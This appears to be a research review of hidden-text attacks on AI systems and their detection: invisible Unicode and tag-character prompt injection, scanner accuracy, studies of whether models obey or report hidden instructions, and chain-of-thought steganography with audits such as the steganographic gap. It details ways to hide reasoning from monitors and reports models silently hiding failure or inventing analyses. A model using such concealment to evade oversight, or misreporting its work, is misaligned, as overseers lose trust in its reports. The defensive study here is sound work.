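A program that finds a suspect character can refuse the file, delete the character or make it visible. Boucher and Anderson say the simplest defence is for compilers to ban direction controls. Programmers who need a control in their program's output can still write its code in visible characters. However, a complete ban would penalise people who need the controls for comments in Arabic or Hebrew, so they suggest banning only unclosed controls. The Unicode Consortium opposes a general ban because mixed-language text needs direction controls to display correctly.

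Deleting the characters is riskier, because it changes honest text without telling anyone. In Persian, the word for "update" becomes the name Behrooz, and in Sinhala, "Sri Lanka" loses its proper shape. Deletion also destroys evidence, because nobody can tell from the cleaned file that someone tampered with it or what the hidden message was. Deletion is harmless in a temporary copy. The skeleton method, for example, removes invisible characters from copies of two strings to compare them, then discards the copies and leaves the originals unchanged.

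Displaying the characters can also mislead. The Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence that reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" and relies on two direction controls for its order. If an editor replaces the controls with visible symbols and ignores their effect, the sentence appears to read "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube". The editor should therefore show the symbols and still apply the controls. The Consortium recommends a faint mark for joiners, which are common in some languages, and a prominent abbreviation for direction controls that open or close a stretch of text.

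A code editor can defeat text-direction tricks without removing or marking anything. It can display the names, symbols and comments on each line in the order the compiler reads them, and let direction controls act only within each piece. A comment then cannot appear to end earlier than it does. Microsoft's Visual Studio (not Visual Studio Code) already lays out the pieces from left to right.

Showing suspect characters helps only if a person looks at them. Nobody checks each message that passes through an automated mail filter, or each of the thousands of files an AI agent reads, so it may be sensible to remove tag characters that are not part of a flag emoji. The system should then keep the original file and record what it removed.

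### Where rules stop

Rules can find many encoded payloads. A scanner can search for a long unbroken string of Base64 characters, decode it and report whether the result is an image, text or a program. But legitimate files contain such strings too, for example when a web page stores a small image as Base64. A decoded program could be part of a normal installer or a tool for stealing passwords. Telling them apart requires knowing what the program does and why it is in the file.

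Sometimes a marketplace can reject a file because of how its code is encoded, without working out what the code does. GlassWorm hid its code in variation selectors, and a long run of those has no ordinary use in an extension, so a marketplace can refuse every upload that contains one. It could not refuse every upload that contains Base64, because too many honest developers use it.

Rules work much less well on the visible text of agent skills. Liu and colleagues studied Skill Scanner, a tool that matches text patterns, and calculated that at most 1.1% of its flags were correct, even if it had caught every malicious skill. They found that it flagged any call to a function named "compile" as a possible code injection, although Python has a harmless function of that name for preparing text searches. It also flagged invented passwords in test files as leaked ones. *SkillsMetric* (2026) used rules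 to score the instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which need commands that look dangerous.

Narrower rules raise fewer false alarms but miss most malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* tested two scanners that look for compact, explicit signs of malware on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. *After the Party* (2026) checked scanner results from OpenClaw's marketplace against an audited sample.

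| Scanner | Tested by | Miss rate | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snyk Agent Scan | *MalSkillBench* | 71% | 2% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 78% | 0.1% |
| Static analysis | *After the Party* | 78% | 5% |

*MalSkillBench* attributes these misses to how people write skills. Harmless and malicious skills both give the agent a role, rules for responding and a goal. The harmful step often looks like reasonable preparation for the task, so detecting it requires judging whether the step serves the skill's stated purpose.

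A fixed rule can misread instructions about human oversight because one word can reverse their meaning, as in "never delete files without asking" and "delete files without asking." *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested scanners on instructions that loosen a user's control over an agent. Without a language model, one scanner flagged 1.6% of them and another flagged 28%. For most scanners, about a quarter of all flags were wrongly placed on instructions that tightened control.

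Skill scanners often flag different skills, as Koc and colleagues found on ClawHub. In another marketplace, *Context Matters* (2026) found that 6,032 of 8,402 flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. But two correct programs with the same list of invisible characters would always flag the same files. Some of the skill scanners use language models, so rules alone don't explain the disagreement. In the *After the Party* audit, however, the language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that should have been flagged, nearly three times the share caught by static analysis.

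## How well do language models notice what humans cannot see?

A language model receives the numbers behind a text, so characters that are invisible to a person might seem trivial for it to find. Tests only partly support this, because finding hidden text involves four separate things:

1. The hidden characters reach the model.
2. The model is able to decode them.
3. It decodes them when nobody has told it to look.
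4. It reports them to the user, instead of ignoring or obeying them.

An AI reviewer needs all four. Suppose a contract contains invisible characters that spell "recommend approval". A model will give the user a clean report if it never receives the characters or receives them as meaningless tokens. It may give the same report if it reads the instruction, rejects it and then writes an ordinary summary.

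### Whether the characters arrive

Some chat products remove invisible characters before the model receives the text. According to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, the security company FireTail found in September 2025 that Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini processed hidden tag characters, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed them first. Removing them protects users from hidden instructions but also prevents the model from reporting them. This result is second-hand and more than a year old, and the products may have changed since.

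In other software, the model receives the characters but the user cannot see them. Before an AI agent can use a new tool, the user often has to approve the tool's description in a dialog box. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that no mainstream terminal, chat program or code editor has a font that draws tag characters. The dialog therefore shows nothing in their place, and the user approves a shorter text than the model will read.

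A model's tokenizer also affects what it can notice. Many tokenizers split a rare character into bytes, but some replace it with a general "unknown" token, so the model can't tell one such character from another. To isolate the effects of tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (*TokSuite*, 2026) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on altered text, including words with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one. Tokenizer design had more effect on how well a model handled the altered text than model size or length of training did. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, so this ranking may not hold for commercial ones.

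A model given a screenshot loses its advantage over a person, because invisible characters don't appear in images. An image can help with look-alike characters, because it preserves the shape that the writer imitated. For this reason, *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test built on altered Chinese characters, presents each example as text or as an image, but it notes that images can introduce reading errors.

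### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models would follow instructions that people cannot see. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, such as "VIOLET". One encoding used eight zero-width characters for each letter, and the other used one tag character.

Graves also varied the help that the model got in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. It got one of the following:

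- no hint
- a statement that certain code points were present and encoded a hidden instruction
- the complete decoding rules
- the complete rules, with a hidden message that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions

Two encodings at four levels of help, plus a control with nothing hidden, make nine versions of each question, for 270 cases in total. Five models answered them with and without a tool for running Python code, usually at least three times per case, producing 8,308 graded outputs.

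| Model | Followed hidden text, no code tool | Followed hidden text, code tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helped so much because a few lines of Python can turn the characters back into letters, which was hard for the models to do directly. When the models followed the hidden text, their answers typically included such code.

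However, these averages come mostly from cases with a hint. Without a hint or the tool, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rates were between 0% and 11%. So the models could often decode the text but seldom did so without a hint.

The effect of the encoding also differed between makers. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions hidden in tag characters every time, but followed those in zero-width characters in only 48% to 68% of cases. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Graves suspects that the tokenizers cause this difference but did not test it. A maker's weakness can also change from one model to the next. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes an earlier account in which GPT-4 and Claude Opus could both understand tag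 characters.

The main problem with using the study to judge reviewers is that it measured obedience rather than detection. The grading program only checked which answer appeared in the output, so a model that decoded the instruction and silently rejected it got the same grade as one that noticed nothing. A model that answered correctly and warned the user about an instruction to say "VIOLET" would have been placed in the category for outputs containing both answers. The meaning of obedience is also somewhat unclear in the hinted cases, because the system prompt announced a hidden instruction and a model might reasonably have taken this as a request to follow it.

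### Noticing without decoding

It may sometimes be enough for a reviewer to notice that a file contains a hidden message and pass it to a person or a decoder, without reading the message itself. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) tested models' ability to detect hidden text separately from their ability to read it. Ten programs each hid the words "Secret Message" as a watermark in the same passage of filler Latin, using invisible characters, unusual spaces or homoglyphs. Six models then had to say whether the passage contained a watermark.

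GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about all ten marked passages and about the clean original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one marked passage, in which look-alike spaces replaced ordinary ones. The smallest model, Teuken 7B, caught only one of the ten.

Extracting the message was much harder. No model recovered the exact words when told which method had hidden the message. When given the method's source code, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each succeeded in five of ten cases, while GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Seven times, Claude answered with some version of "Hello" or "Hello World" instead of reporting that it had failed. None of the models had a tool for running code.

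By late 2025, the best models could notice hidden characters when asked. Their false alarm rate is unknown because Hellmeier used only one clean passage and ran each test once.

### Reading through odd characters

People often miss errors when proofreading their own writing because they know what it should say. Language models seem to have a similar problem, and models that handle damaged text better have less reason to mention the damage.

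Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible variation selectors after every character of school mathematics problems. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 94.4% of the clean problems, 88.5% with one selector per character, and 70.6% with three, when most of the input was noise. Other models did far worse. With one selector per character, Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% and Llama 3.1 70B from 93.6% to 10%.

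In about two thirds of its answers without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it. Two thirds of those versions contained an error or left out something important. In the remaining answers it went straight to the solution, as Llama did 95% of the time. A user reading one of the clean versions would see an ordinary sentence, perhaps a slightly wrong one, with no warning about the original text.

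Zhuo and colleagues did not count how often models told the user about the odd characters. In a related test, they split clean text into single-character tokens, and the models neither remarked on this nor tried to undo it. The researchers hypothesize that the models may filter out the noise before they write anything. They found that Qwen restored whole words instead of copying letters one at a time, and that some of its attention heads, the parts of the network that select which tokens to draw on, concentrated on the visible characters.

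Whatever mechanism lets Qwen cope with invisible characters, it works less well as the text gets longer. Adding a long passage of irrelevant background had no effect on accuracy when the text was clean, but lowered it from 57.5% to 22.3% when the text had one invisible selector per character. On problems without the added passage, telling the model that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and that it should remove them first raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

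Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, give clearer examples of silent repair. They asked ChatGPT to prove or disprove a statement about the product "7x" and y, with a look-alike character in place of the 7. ChatGPT proved the statement for x and y and did not mention the change. In another test, the researchers deleted the word "rational" from the true textbook statement that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. The altered statement is false, since the square root of 2 times itself is 2. The models put the word back without comment and declared the statement true.

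These are chosen examples that use famous textbook problems, which the models had probably seen many times, so they do not show how common silent repair is. But they do show how it can harm a review. A reviewer that silently corrects a text judges the corrected version instead of the original, so it can miss a deception in the part it corrected.

### Telling the user

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured reporting directly, with newer models. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts on a simulated notice board, such as the status of a booking. In most sessions the record also held a message addressed to a different AI, which was either harmless or asked for something like cancelling the booking and concealing it. Each message was in plain English or in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the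 alphabet. The user also asked for a reference code that appeared only inside the message, so the models had a reason to examine it.

In half the sessions the user added one sentence: "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents."

| Form of the message | User told, no request to report | User told, with the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain English | 18 of 256 | 243 of 256 |
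| ROT13 | 2 of 256 | 140 of 256 |

The request greatly increased reporting even for plain English messages, which needed no decoding. With the request, GPT-5.6 Sol reported all 64 encoded messages, Gemini 3 Flash reported 56, Qwen 3.5 reported 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 7. Claude's count is weak evidence about the model because its provider's safety filter had blocked 87 of its 128 encoded sessions.

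Gemini's result also shows that a model can report a message it has only partly decoded. Gemini recovered the exact reference code, six random letters, in at most 14 of its 128 encoded sessions. Such a code is hard to decipher without an error, but a sentence with several errors can still be recognisable.

Some models understood a message but did not tell the user about it. Guey and colleagues read the models' private notes and verified 11 such cases in ordinary sessions, all with plain-English messages. In one, Gemini noted that the message asked another AI to post a private filename and that it would not comply, then gave the user the correct answer without mentioning the message. For encoded messages, the researchers verified the same silence only in seven sessions where they had told the model to write down each source's audience and requested actions. Such silence is defensible in an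 assistant asked only for a booking status, but in a reviewer it would count as a miss.

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, code proposals and comments on GitHub for text that the site does not display. They found 43 real attempts to hijack other people's AI agents. All 43 were in HTML comments, which are notes in the underlying text that a web page leaves out but a model can read as ordinary English. The researchers replayed each attack once to five models, which played the targeted agents and had imitation tools.

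| Model | Obeyed | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 |

Whether a model resists an attack is evidently a poor guide to whether it will report it. Terra and Opus never obeyed the hidden instructions, but Terra mentioned three attacks and Opus mentioned none. Opus gave no answer for about half the items, from which a maintainer might realize that something was wrong but not what it was. The models were sorting bug reports or reviewing code, and nobody had asked them to watch for hidden instructions.

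*Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a smaller test of consumer products by Search Engine World, had a similar result. One assistant obeyed the instruction hidden in a web page and three warned the user. ChatGPT failed to open the page, so it could not have done either. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) argues that tests of a defence should also record whether the operator learns of a blocked attack. In its runs with leading models, only one attack succeeded, and the agent told the user only that the requested task was done.

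### Packages and compiled programs

Reviewing software also means judging what the code does, and language models have done this well for packages of readable code. *MOLOT System Card* (2026) cites SecurityAI, a language-model pipeline that examined 5,115 JavaScript packages from npm. Of the packages it flagged, 99% were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of malicious packages it caught, was 97%. The two figures imply that it missed about 5% of the malicious packages. It did much better than CodeQL, a rule-based tool.

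Other rule-based tools come closer. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. The best, IntelGuard, had an F1 score of 96%, and GuardDog, which uses rules, had 93%. But rule-based tools vary a great deal. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested tools on packages from PyPI, the main library for Python, and found that GuardDog wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, while Bandit4Mal, another rule-based tool, wrongly flagged 71%. Bandit4Mal treated almost any web address as suspicious, including links to a project's own documentation.

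Such test sets, in which up to half the packages are malicious, understate the burden of false alarms in a real library, where attacks are rare. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (2025). PyPI's maintainers suggested limiting the time spent reviewing false alarms to 20 minutes a week. Tuning the study's own detector to stay within that limit meant that it caught only 43% of the malicious packages in 37 days of new uploads, while raising 81 false alarms, about two a day.

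Compiled programs are harder to check because they contain only machine instructions. Analysts use a decompiler to turn these back into approximate source code, without the original names and comments. For *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the software company Quesma planted backdoors in compiled programs and gave AI agents standard decompilers. Quesma reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors and often flagged safe programs as dangerous. In a discussion copied on Brian Lovin's website, one of the benchmark's makers calls the tasks entry level, and a reader objects that a competent attacker would have disguised the backdoors, which nobody had done for the test. However, several generations of stronger models have appeared since.

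A newer study, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), compares models with people. The researchers gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier experiment. One program uses Base64 encoding, compression and encryption on its messages. The researchers scored every written analysis on the same seven points of understanding.

| Analyst | Messaging program (of 7) | File manager (of 7) |
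| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models matched the best people and took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the people. This is the best evidence so far that models can do the difficult part of the job, which comes after decoding. But the task was to explain a program, not to decide whether it was malicious, so the study did not measure miss or false-alarm rates. The programs were also small and may have been in the models' training data. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) found that unseen programs of realistic size are essential for judging such agents.

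The weaker models sometimes wrote full analyses after little investigation, which matters for anyone who reads an AI reviewer's report. In 17 runs, a model scored zero. In about 12 of those, it made at most two meaningful tool calls but still submitted a full written analysis, most of it invented.

In *Reversing at Scale*, Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) ran VirusTotal's AI analysis on 9,981 Apple programs that the service first received on a single day. The AI found several pieces of malware that no antivirus program had flagged and helped identify 30 antivirus false alarms, which the antivirus makers later corrected. Nobody checked all the programs by hand, so how much malware it missed is unknown.

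### What a reviewer needs besides the model

The reviewer needs the whole file in its stored form. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes PyGuard, a detector that examines the Python files in a package, and lists 19 malicious packages that it missed. None of the 19 had the harmful code in the files PyGuard examined. Eight loaded a malicious package from elsewhere, six fetched their harmful code only when they ran, and five kept it in non-Python files.

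Stored text alone can also mislead. In December 2025 the security company LayerX built a web page whose stored text looked like fan fiction about a video game, while the browser displayed instructions that would give an attacker control of the reader's computer. All 11 assistants that LayerX asked said the page was safe. In this case, a person could see something that the models could not. A reviewer checking whether a page deceives people should therefore get a picture of the page as well as its stored text, and compare the two.

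An AI reviewer also needs a way to decode what it finds. A scanner is enough for invisible characters, and a decompiler is enough for compiled programs. How the model receives the output can matter as much as which model is used. In Doria and colleagues' study, the small model Gemma 4 scored 3.2 on the messaging program when it had to request the code piece by piece, and 6.8 when it received all of the decompiled code at once. Providing all the code at once works only for programs that fit into a model's input.

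The code tool that let models read hidden text in Reverse CAPTCHA also made them more likely to obey it. It is safer to have a separate program decode the text and give it to the model, clearly marked as material for inspection. The model may still obey an instruction in the decoded text, but it doesn't have to discover the message while doing another job.

Finally, models need to be told to look for hidden instructions. In *When Skills Lie* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air both followed instructions hidden in the comments of an agent skill. With a defensive prompt, both said they would ignore the suspicious instructions. That was a single demonstration, but Nakibly and Babo's study has a similar contrast on a larger scale. They found their attacks using Luna and Terra, the two OpenAI models in their replay. A scanner extracted the hidden text and passed it to Luna as marked data, Luna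 was asked whether it was an attack on an AI agent, and Terra checked whatever Luna had flagged. Both models flagged the attacks in that role, but as working agents each pointed out only three of them. Their miss rate cannot be calculated from this search, because any attack that Luna failed to flag never entered the collection.

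## What if the hidden message leaves no visible or statistical trace?

The tricks covered so far leave something odd in the file, such as a rare code point or a string that software can decode. Steganography can avoid this by hiding a message in the choice between ordinary words. The text reads well, and only someone who knows the code can extract the message. Every character is normal, so a scanner has no suspect characters to search for. An AI reviewer also loses the advantage it had with invisible characters, because a person can see everything the model receives.

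### The prisoners and the warden

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

Suppose two prisoners agreed before their arrest that a letter beginning "Hi" means "tonight" and one beginning "Hello" means "not tonight". If the sender has always used the two greetings equally often, and the two messages are equally likely, the letters look exactly as they always did. Even a warden who has studied years of the sender's letters cannot tell whether a greeting means anything.

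The classical definition of steganography generalises this example. Hiding is perfectly secure if every possible text is as likely to appear in innocent correspondence as when the sender is hiding a message. Bayes' rule shows why no reader can then detect the message. A warden who thinks that one letter in 100 hides a message starts with odds of 1 to 99. Reading a letter multiplies those odds by the probability of that text if the sender is hiding a message, divided by its probability if the sender is not. This ratio is always 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. More skill or computing power would not help the warden, because the text holds no evidence either way. Weaker definitions allow small differences between the two probabilities, or allow differences that no reader with realistic computing power can find.

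In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 method that achieves perfect security in practice. They expect such methods to become more practical as text generators improve, since natural language offers many ways to continue a sentence. However, the proof of security covers only the text. A warden who also watches the second prisoner may notice that the prisoner visits the fence every night that a letter begins with "Hi".

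### Why a model's reasoning has no innocent baseline

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch plans that the final answer would not reveal. A model that could hide its real reasoning inside an innocent-looking chain of thought would defeat this check.

The warden can collect letters the prisoners wrote before they had anything to hide and use them for comparison. Nobody has an equivalent collection for a model's reasoning. To build one, a developer would have to pick out chains of thought that contain no hidden messages, but there is no test for identifying them. Using another model's reasoning doesn't solve this, because normal reasoning differs a great deal between models and training methods.

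Developers often resort to asking a language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that this check misses well-hidden content, which looks normal, and can flag strange text that may be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a passage in which OpenAI's o3 model used words in a very unusual way, and nobody knows whether it was a code.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has tried a different test. By Anwar and colleagues' account from April 2026, it was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. The test has three steps:

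1. Collect chains of thought from the trained model and have another model paraphrase them.
2. Train one copy of the original, less trained model on the real chains of thought and another copy on the paraphrases.
3. Compare the two copies. If the copy trained on the real text does better, the exact wording may have carried something that the paraphrase destroyed.

Equal scores don't rule out hidden content, because some codes survive paraphrasing and the copy may fail to learn a code that the trained model uses. Unequal scores may only mean that the paraphraser dropped some legitimate steps.

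### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose watching what a message allows its reader to do. They reason that people and machines hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should eventually change somebody's actions.

The method compares a receiver, which can decode the message, with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. An auditor gives both the same task, with known correct answers, and scores each with and without the message. When the message is a chain of thought, the same model is both sender and receiver.

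The calculation is:

- gain = best score with the message − best score without it
- steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain
- normalised gap = steganographic gap ÷ receiver's gain

"Best score" means the best that any agent of that kind could achieve, which researchers have to estimate by trying different prompts. For example, suppose the message has these effects on accuracy:

| | Without the message | With the message | Gain |
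| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receiver | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Sentinel | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

The message raised the receiver's score by 50 points and the sentinel's by 20, so the steganographic gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points and the normalised gap is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The sentinel could not use 60% of the help that the message gave the receiver. If both had gained 50 points, the gap would be zero, even if the sentinel had started from a lower score.

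The measure depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on how much of it there is. A single hidden word can produce a large gap if it tells the receiver which of two answers is right, while a long hidden poem irrelevant to the task produces none. The gap can therefore reveal even a perfectly secure message, which no analysis of the text could detect.

### Experiments with the gap

Current models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues had to create the concealment themselves. In the simplest experiment, the model Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The receiver saw the original text, and the sentinel saw a copy with a varying share of the words in the ROT13 cipher. With no words in cipher, a sentinel identical to the receiver had a normalised gap of 0. The gap rose smoothly with the share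 of ciphered words and reached 1 when every word was in cipher.

Another experiment trained models to use code words while tracking whether a coin showed heads or tails. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, a second used those words plus an alternative for each, and a third used no code. The four-word model had a gap of 0.92 when the sentinel was the model with no code, but only 0.29 when the sentinel was the two-word model. The two-word model had a gap of 0.70 when the sentinel was the model with no code. The sentinel lacked two code words in both of the last two pairings, so the number of missing words is a poor guide to how much a sentinel can infer.

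In the most realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher. The model had to solve programming problems while planting a back door that a secret input would open, and the auditor had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap widened as training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help them decode each other's reasoning, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards made it less likely to attempt the decoding.

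A gap can also shrink when the sentinel gets help. In the coin puzzle, letting the sentinel reason longer reduced the gap because it more often decoded "Sun" as heads. The researchers also trained a small model to paraphrase the coded reasoning and rewarded it for closing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the content usable for the sentinel. Ordinary paraphrasing may instead make the content unusable for both the sentinel and the receiver.

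These experiments show that the measure responds as it should when researchers know what is hidden. They are weaker evidence that it would catch real steganography, because they made text hard to read but mostly did not make it look innocent. Any reader would notice a cipher, and the code words in the coin puzzle stand out too.

In one experiment that did use innocent-looking text, the gap was not positive. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then accept or reject them from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Training penalised any mention of nationality but rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The model matched the biased decisions about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a rule based on income and expenses.

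An untrained copy of the model predicted the decisions from the summaries as accurately as the trained model, at 88%. By the researchers' definition this was not steganography, since any capable reader could use the tone. A bank that relied on a gap in accuracy between the two models would have found nothing, although every summary was slanted. When the auditor's task was to guess the applicant's nationality, the summary helped neither model. Anwar and colleagues note that in a similar experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), much longer training turned an openly readable code into a private one, which did produce a gap.

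### What the gap can miss

The auditor has to choose the right task in advance. Anwar and colleagues showed this with ROT13, which changes letters but leaves digits alone. Ciphering the reasoning produced almost no gap when the task was to find the answer to a mathematics problem, because the sentinel could still read the numbers. The same cipher produced a large gap when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. An auditor who had checked only the mathematics would have judged the text harmless. The researchers recommend a set of tasks based on known threats, but this still leaves out threats nobody has thought of.

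The method also assumes that the auditor can replay the message safely and that the message affects the receiver's behaviour during the test. An instruction such as "do nothing until March" might not affect any score in February.

A receiver that suspects an audit could also hide the gap by deliberately making poor use of the message, which would lower its gain. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds, because a model that ignored its own reasoning completely would look odd. It would have to do only about as well as the sentinel, whose ability it may not know. Auditors can make this harder by using several sentinels and keeping their identities secret.

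A positive gap doesn't prove intent either. The sentinel may just be less capable, or the researchers may have prompted it badly. If the gap persists with several strong sentinels, deliberate hiding becomes more likely. But researchers testing the most capable model may not have a trusted sentinel that is equally capable.

### How well models can hide messages and reasoning

The need for such tests depends on what models can do. To pass on a hidden message, a model only has to disguise content it already has. This is much easier than reasoning steganographically, which requires the model to work out something new, step by step, in text that seems to be about another subject.

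*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that leading models could pass hidden messages. According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), the earlier study's best result for hidden reasoning was keeping track of a two-valued state through a few changes. When Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate it, they concluded that the small improvement probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

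In the researchers' own experiments, a model had to answer an ordinary request while secretly tracking something else, such as which of five cups hid a ball after a series of moves. It had to record each step of the secret task in the form of its answer. GPT-5-mini then rated how suspicious the answer looked. The researchers switched off the models' normal reasoning, so the models could not do the secret task there.

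Eight leading models tried this with an explanation of the code and worked examples. Several could accurately pass on values they were given without arousing suspicion, but almost none could do the same with values they had to compute. The models typically got the first few computed values right and then did no better than guessing. The researchers think the models worked out the first steps internally and only wrote down the results, instead of using the hidden notes to calculate the next step.

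Training directly on correct examples helped, but hidden reasoning still took far more training. The table shows how many training steps models needed to reach 95% accuracy on a task involving a running total.

| Model | Passing on hidden values | Hidden reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
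| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |

All of them learned to reason in an openly illegible code within 200 steps, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining the skills. Schulz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is hard because the model has to read its last hidden value, calculate the next, encode it and continue a sensible answer while producing a single token.

Hidden reasoning became easy for GPT-5.5 when the visible task was a packing puzzle. The model had to try several ways of filling a bag and choose the best, and it could encode hidden information in its choice of which ones to try. It kept track of a hidden state for 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it could write nothing down. None of the other eight models managed this without training.

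A large Qwen model also learned to do it with training. The prompt described the code, but only a correct final answer was rewarded, and within 30 training steps the model was using the code to reach that answer. When the researchers changed one value in the hidden notes of successfully trained models, most of the models carried the error forward, which is good evidence that they were calculating from the notes.

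For now, these results are mildly reassuring about the chain of thought. The researchers asked for the behaviour, supplied the code and rewarded its use, and most models still failed. But they applied the strongest training mainly to small and medium-sized models, and the more capable model did better wherever hidden reasoning appeared. They also warn that the records of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, which may offer the same freedom as the packing puzzle.

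### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that this can pass on a trait even when the text has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
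2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says "cat".

The teacher didn't choose the numbers to communicate, and the lists contain no code for a human or AI reviewer to break. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes, and a student built from the same original model picks up the preference while learning to imitate them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect, but finding them requires knowing what the other teachers would have written.

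Skills can also pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment with a teacher model that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved by 16.8 percentage points over the original model. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 26.6%. In a variant of the experiment, a student reached 59.8%.

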